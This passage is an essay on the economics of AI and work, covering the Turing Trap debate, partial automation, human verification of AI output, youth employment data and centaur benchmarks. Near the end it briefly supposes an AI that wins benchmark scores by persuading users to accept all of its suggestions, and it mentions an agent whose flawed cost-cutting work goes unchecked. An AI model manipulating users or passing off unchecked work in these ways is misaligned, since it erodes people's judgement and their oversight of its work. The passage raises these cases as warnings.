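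To support the third premise, he imagines that the mythical inventor Daedalus automated every job in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had leisure and plenty of clay pots, but their health and living standards would have been far below ours. Most of the value created since then came from new goods and services, and 60% of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

Brynjolfsson's comparison shows that new things matter more than cheaper old ones, but not that only augmentation can produce them. The Greeks would have had plenty of time to invent things once machines did their work, and a machine that matched people at research could invent things itself. The comparison works best for machines that copy a fixed list of existing tasks.

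The fourth premise is that incentives favour imitation and replacement. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they know the task is possible, and because it is hard to think of a new task that is both useful and achievable. Executives can put a machine into an existing job without redesigning the business, and can easily measure what they save. According to Brynjolfsson, lawmakers have made the tax system favour replacing workers too. In 2021 the top federal tax rate in the United States was 37% on wages but 20% on long-term capital gains, and wages were also subject to payroll taxes.

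He imagines two companies that each use AI to make $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand employees and the other with none. Both may pay the same corporate tax, but only the first generates payroll taxes and taxes on its workers' incomes. That difference doesn't prove that the tax system distorts anyone's choice, because the first company also created the wages that the government taxes.

A single hiring decision shows the distortion better. Suppose a worker would do a job for $80 a day after tax, and taxes raise the cost to her employer to $110. A machine could do the same job for $85 plus $5 in tax. The employer buys the machine, though the worker would have been cheaper if neither were taxed. (The numbers are invented.)

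Brynjolfsson would tax wages and capital income equally, or even favour wages, rather than ask officials to decide which technologies augment people. But low taxes on capital also make bulldozers cheaper, and bulldozers are one of his examples of augmentation. The tax argument is therefore stronger evidence that employers may hire too few people for the machines they have than that they buy the wrong kind of machine.

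### Who gains when a machine copies an expert

Agrawal and colleagues agree that AI researchers often try to match human performance, but they deny that this goal determines who gains. AI often copies a skill that only a few well-paid people have, and a cheap copy of that skill lets many people who lack it do the rest of the job.

London taxi drivers typically studied for three or four years to memorise the city's streets. Phones now give anyone the best route. Taxi drivers' wages have fallen, but anyone who can drive can now compete for the work. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times as many people drove for Uber, though many presumably drove part-time.

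In their mathematical model, adapted from one by the economist Daron Acemoglu, a job consists of two tasks, and only the first needs a rare skill. Suppose treating a patient takes an hour of diagnosis and an hour of care, and earns a clinic $100. A doctor can do both, so she treats one patient every two hours. A nurse is just as good at care but can't diagnose, so she works elsewhere for $60 per two hours.

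Now an AI takes over diagnosis for $20 a patient, and either of them can spend both hours on care. In the model, splitting up a job loses some efficiency, so suppose they each treat 1.5 patients rather than 2. Each then brings in $150, of which $30 pays for the AI. The table shows the most that each could earn in two hours if the clinic kept no profit.

| | Doctor | Nurse |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | $100 | $60 |
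| AI costs $20 a patient | $120 | $120 |
| AI costs $20, and the clinic's fee falls to $80 | $90 | $90 |
| AI costs $60 a patient | $100 | $60 |

In the second row, the doctor and the nurse both gain, but the doctor loses her advantage. Agrawal and colleagues call this the Turing Transformation. The third row adds an effect the model leaves out, since treating many more patients may push the fee down. The doctor then earns less than before, as the taxi drivers did, while the nurse still gains.

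In the last row, the AI's owner charges so much that the nurse would do no better at the clinic than elsewhere, and the doctor goes back to making her own diagnoses. Agrawal and colleagues say it is an open question whether owners of AI will have enough market power to do this. In Acemoglu's version of the model, every worker already has the rare skill, so nobody is in the nurse's position to benefit. Wages in this version can fall if the AI is expensive or splitting the job loses a lot of efficiency.

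The best real example of an AI helping novices by imitating experts comes from a study that Brynjolfsson himself co-wrote. A software support call centre introduced an AI that suggested what staff should tell customers. According to *What is really happening to jobs?*, an evidence review from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), novices and less skilled workers resolved 30% more problems per hour. The most skilled did not improve, and the quality of their answers fell slightly. Agrawal and colleagues say the novices seem to have learned what their better colleagues would do.

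SIEPR describes an experiment in Kenya in which less skilled entrepreneurs had lower revenues and profits with an AI adviser than without one. They tended to act on generic advice that didn't suit their business, while more skilled entrepreneurs picked out the suggestions that suited theirs.

Agrawal and colleagues add that machines that do what people can't have sometimes increased inequality. Computers and the internet helped educated workers most, and computers displaced many clerks and bookkeepers. Agrawal and colleagues therefore advise engineers to look for skills that earn unusually high pay and build machines that let many more people benefit from those skills.

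Their reply works only if people are still needed for the second task. The nurse gains because the AI can diagnose but can't give care. If the same system could do both, she would be no better off than the doctor. That possibility was easier to rule out for prediction software, which they mostly had in mind, than for AI agents.

The AI can also augment the nurse in the economists' sense, by letting her do work that was closed to her, while still replacing human judgement. If she accepts every diagnosis it gives, it has replaced the doctor's judgement about what is wrong with the patient, and she has not added her own.

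### Why a firm might automate only part of a task

The Turing Trap suggests that firms will keep automating as machines improve. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, argue that partial automation is often cheapest. Making an AI fairly accurate may cost little, but each further improvement costs more than the last because it needs more data, more computing power or a larger model. Eventually, an improvement costs more than it saves in wages.

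Suppose a factory spends $100,000 a year on people who inspect parts. The costs below are invented and in thousands of dollars.

| Share of inspection done by AI | Cost of the AI | Remaining wages | Total | Total if ten factories share the AI's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 10 | 50 | 60 | 51 |
| 80% | 30 | 20 | 50 | 23 |
| 95% | 70 | 5 | 75 | 12 |
| 100% | 200 | 0 | 200 | 20 |

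A factory that pays for its own system should automate 80% of the work. Full automation is possible but would cost four times as much. If ten factories share one system, each should automate 95%, which leaves people with 5% of the work instead of 20%.

Li and colleagues estimate these costs for computer vision, AI that interprets images. They treat a task as a set of classifications, such as deciding which fault a part has, and assume that the time a person needs depends on how much uncertainty remains. Identifying one of eight equally likely faults takes three yes-or-no questions. If the AI narrows them down to two, the person needs only one question, which is about two-thirds less work.

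They apply this to 420 tasks in 263 occupations, using a survey of 3,778 people on how accurate each task has to be. When each firm develops its own system, automation is worthwhile for work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for these tasks, mostly through partial automation. The share is much higher if the whole economy shares one system, and firms that adopt it then usually automate the large majority of the task.

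The result depends on the last few points of accuracy staying expensive for the firm. A general-purpose model spreads its development cost over millions of users, which puts most firms closer to the last column of the table. The method also measures the time people save, so it can't show whether the work left to them involves any judgement.

### People as checkers

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (February 2026), Catalini, Hui and Wu expect automation to become very cheap and people's capacity to check machines' work to become the scarce resource. Their model compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. The cost of automation keeps falling as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates. The cost of verification falls much more slowly because people have limited time and experience. The model uses these two costs to divide work into four zones.

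| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

They say AI first caught on for chat, images and short pieces of code because people can check these in seconds. Longer work by agents is more likely to fall in the runaway risk zone. The travel plan that cut costs by 10% is a small example. The manager could check the total at a glance, but she would have had to go through the trips one by one to find out whether the agent had cancelled the wrong ones.

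A firm may still profit from using such work unchecked, because it saves the cost of checking and other people bear part of any harm. Catalini and colleagues therefore want firms to be liable for that harm. They also criticise economists, including Agrawal and colleagues, for assuming that human judgement will remain the scarce complement to AI. They argue that agents that plan and act on their own increasingly supply the judgement too.

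In their account, people stay valuable mainly by setting goals for machines, or by verifying the results and taking responsibility for them, except in work that people value because a person does it. But they expect fewer people to be able to check results competently. Beginners learn to check by doing routine work, which firms are now automating, and experts' recorded decisions become training data for the systems that replace them.

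The theory assumes that machines can't take over much of the checking. Catalini and colleagues say that an AI checking another AI creates false confidence because the two share blind spots, and accurate language models do tend to share errors. But a program can test whether code runs correctly, or whether each step of a mathematical proof is valid, without relying on an AI's opinion or a human reader.

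They also assume that people can check the machine's decisions if given time. Bainbridge's objection applies here, since a person whose judgement is worse than the machine's has no good way to tell which of its decisions to reject. Someone could still be paid to sign for the result and take the blame if it was wrong, but that wouldn't mean they had judged anything.

### What has happened to jobs

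If the first premise of the Turing Trap is right, employment should fall where AI does people's work but not where it helps them do it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, tested this with monthly payroll records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could affect, and used data on what people ask Claude to estimate whether AI mostly does the tasks in each occupation or helps people do them.

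The November 2025 version of "Canaries in the Coal Mine?" reports that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 6% since late 2022, while employment of older workers in those occupations had grown by 6% to 9%. Employment of young workers fell mainly in occupations where people used AI to automate tasks, and grew in those where people used it most to augment their work.

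The latest revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), covers the period to June 2026. It reports that young workers' employment fell about 11% in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the others. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so employment in the exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15% a year earlier. Most of the gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people, rather than from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. The paper finds no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job loss across the economy.

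The evidence only partly supports the contrast between automating work and augmenting it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported in October 2026 that young workers' employment had done worse in occupations where a larger share of AI use automated work, but it found no clear relationship with the share that augmented work. So there is little evidence that augmentation creates jobs for young workers.

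Critics mostly object to the timing. Iscenko and Curto Millet, in a paper for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), point out that almost half of the decline for young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. ChatGPT was then only seven months old, and few firms could have reorganised around it. SIEPR cites research that hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Remote work may also have made firms less keen to hire beginners, because they learn less away from the office.

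In their reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say that interest rates do not explain well why hiring fell so much more for beginners. The gap has also kept growing long after rates peaked. But they partly concede the point about timing. With the fullest set of statistical controls, the decline becomes clear only in 2024, and other causes probably explain the earlier fall.

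They also acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the differences began before generative AI was widely used, and that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They describe their results as early indicators rather than proof that AI caused the decline.

Other data show little or no effect. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found that recent graduates' unemployment did not spike in the summer of 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. SIEPR found that unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 among the least exposed. A large Danish study found that AI had changed how workers spent their time but not their employment, hours or earnings. These results could all be compatible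 with the payroll data if young people who can't get programming jobs find other work and so aren't unemployed.

The evidence doesn't fully support either side of the economists' argument. Base pay has hardly changed, so it doesn't yet show the loss of bargaining power in the second premise, though wages are often slow to adjust. Customer service is a difficult case for Agrawal and colleagues, because the call-centre AI helped novices most, yet young people's employment in that occupation has fallen sharply. If each novice can handle more calls, a firm may need fewer novices. Brynjolfsson points out that after jet engines made pilots more productive, air travel grew so much that airlines employed more pilots, but demand for customer service may not grow that much.

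The data also can't show whose judgement is involved. Kulveit and colleagues report that 52% of the tasks in Anthropic's usage data now count as augmenting, up from 47% in 2025. An automatic classifier counts collaboration as augmentation and full delegation as automation. The analysts who adopted an agent's preferences were also collaborating with it, so an occupation full of such people could count as augmented even if AI made most of its judgement calls.

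### Paid projects that AI can do alone

Employment data show what firms have done so far, which depends on much more than what AI can do. The Remote Labor Index measures more directly whether AI could replace workers. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients paid professionals to do, and counts how often people judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% at high effort, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

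This undermines a reassurance that was reasonable in 2022, when Brynjolfsson wrote that automating a whole job was often "brutally difficult" and cited a study of 950 occupations that found none in which machine learning could do every task. A freelance project is less than a whole job, but it is a complete piece of paid work that usually includes several tasks.

If a client gave the agent 100 such projects, a score of 41.3% means that about 59 of the results would fall short of a professional's. The client would have to work out which ones, which takes a minute for some projects but requires another professional for others. The score therefore doesn't mean that clients could replace 41.3% of freelancers. The index also doesn't test freelancers working with the agent, so it can't show whether they would add anything to the 41 good results or fix many of the others.

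### Benchmarks for people working with AI

Brynjolfsson wants to change benchmarks like this one. Developers compete for high scores, so he expects them to build AI that works alone if the tests reward it. *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (Haupt and Brynjolfsson, 2025) proposes "centaur evaluations", which test a person and an AI solving a task together. The name comes from centaur chess, in which people play with the help of a program.

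Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, a page about the project, explains how to score one. The team's performance *Y* depends on the amount of computing *K* and the minutes of human time *L*:

*Y* = *f*(*K*, *L*)

Testers would report *f*(0, *L*) for the person alone, *f*(*K*, 0) for the AI alone and *f*(*K*, *L*) for both, along with how much *Y* rises with each extra minute of human time. In the liver clinic, adding the AI raised the doctor's score by 8 scans in 100, but adding the doctor lowered the AI's score by 4, so a developer could advertise a success by publishing only the first number.

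Kulveit and colleagues, who also want developers to test teams, describe a first test in which programmers would fix real faults in public software alone, with an AI in real time, or with an AI that works separately and reports back. In a fourth condition, the AI would work alone. The programmers would also solve problems without help before and after, to show whether working with the AI had improved or weakened their skills. Few existing benchmarks measure this, and the comparison would identify a system that raises scores today by letting its users forget how to do the work.

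The main practical objection is that testing with real people takes more time and money. A developer can run an automatic test on a new model overnight, but recruiting and paying people takes weeks, and their skill and effort vary. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using automatic tests for routine screening, simulated people for quick comparisons, and real people for systems close to release. They admit that simulated people probably show too little bias and fatigue. Simulated users might also catch mistakes that real ones would miss, since some digital twins knew answers that their originals didn't.

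Nobody proposes to abandon tests of AI working alone, because some systems have to work without human help. A self-driving car, for example, needs to be safe when its passenger is asleep.

If Agrawal and colleagues are right in their reply that the engineer's goal doesn't determine who gains, changing the benchmark may not change who gains either. An AI that scored well when working with radiologists might let a hospital employ half as many, while one built to diagnose alone might give nurses better jobs. Haupt and Brynjolfsson could answer that benchmarks still affect which abilities developers work on, such as asking a user what she wants or admitting uncertainty. That seems likely, but nobody has shown that it would affect employment, and the Stanford lab's centaur evaluations are still in preparation.

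A team score can also reward replacement. If the AI is better than its user, the easiest way to get a high score is to make the AI so persuasive that she accepts everything it suggests, like the clerk in the benefits office. An extra minute of her time would then add almost nothing to the score, so a benchmark that reported how much it added would expose the problem on tasks with right answers. On tasks without right answers, testers would have to give the same AI to users with different priorities and check whether they still made different decisions.
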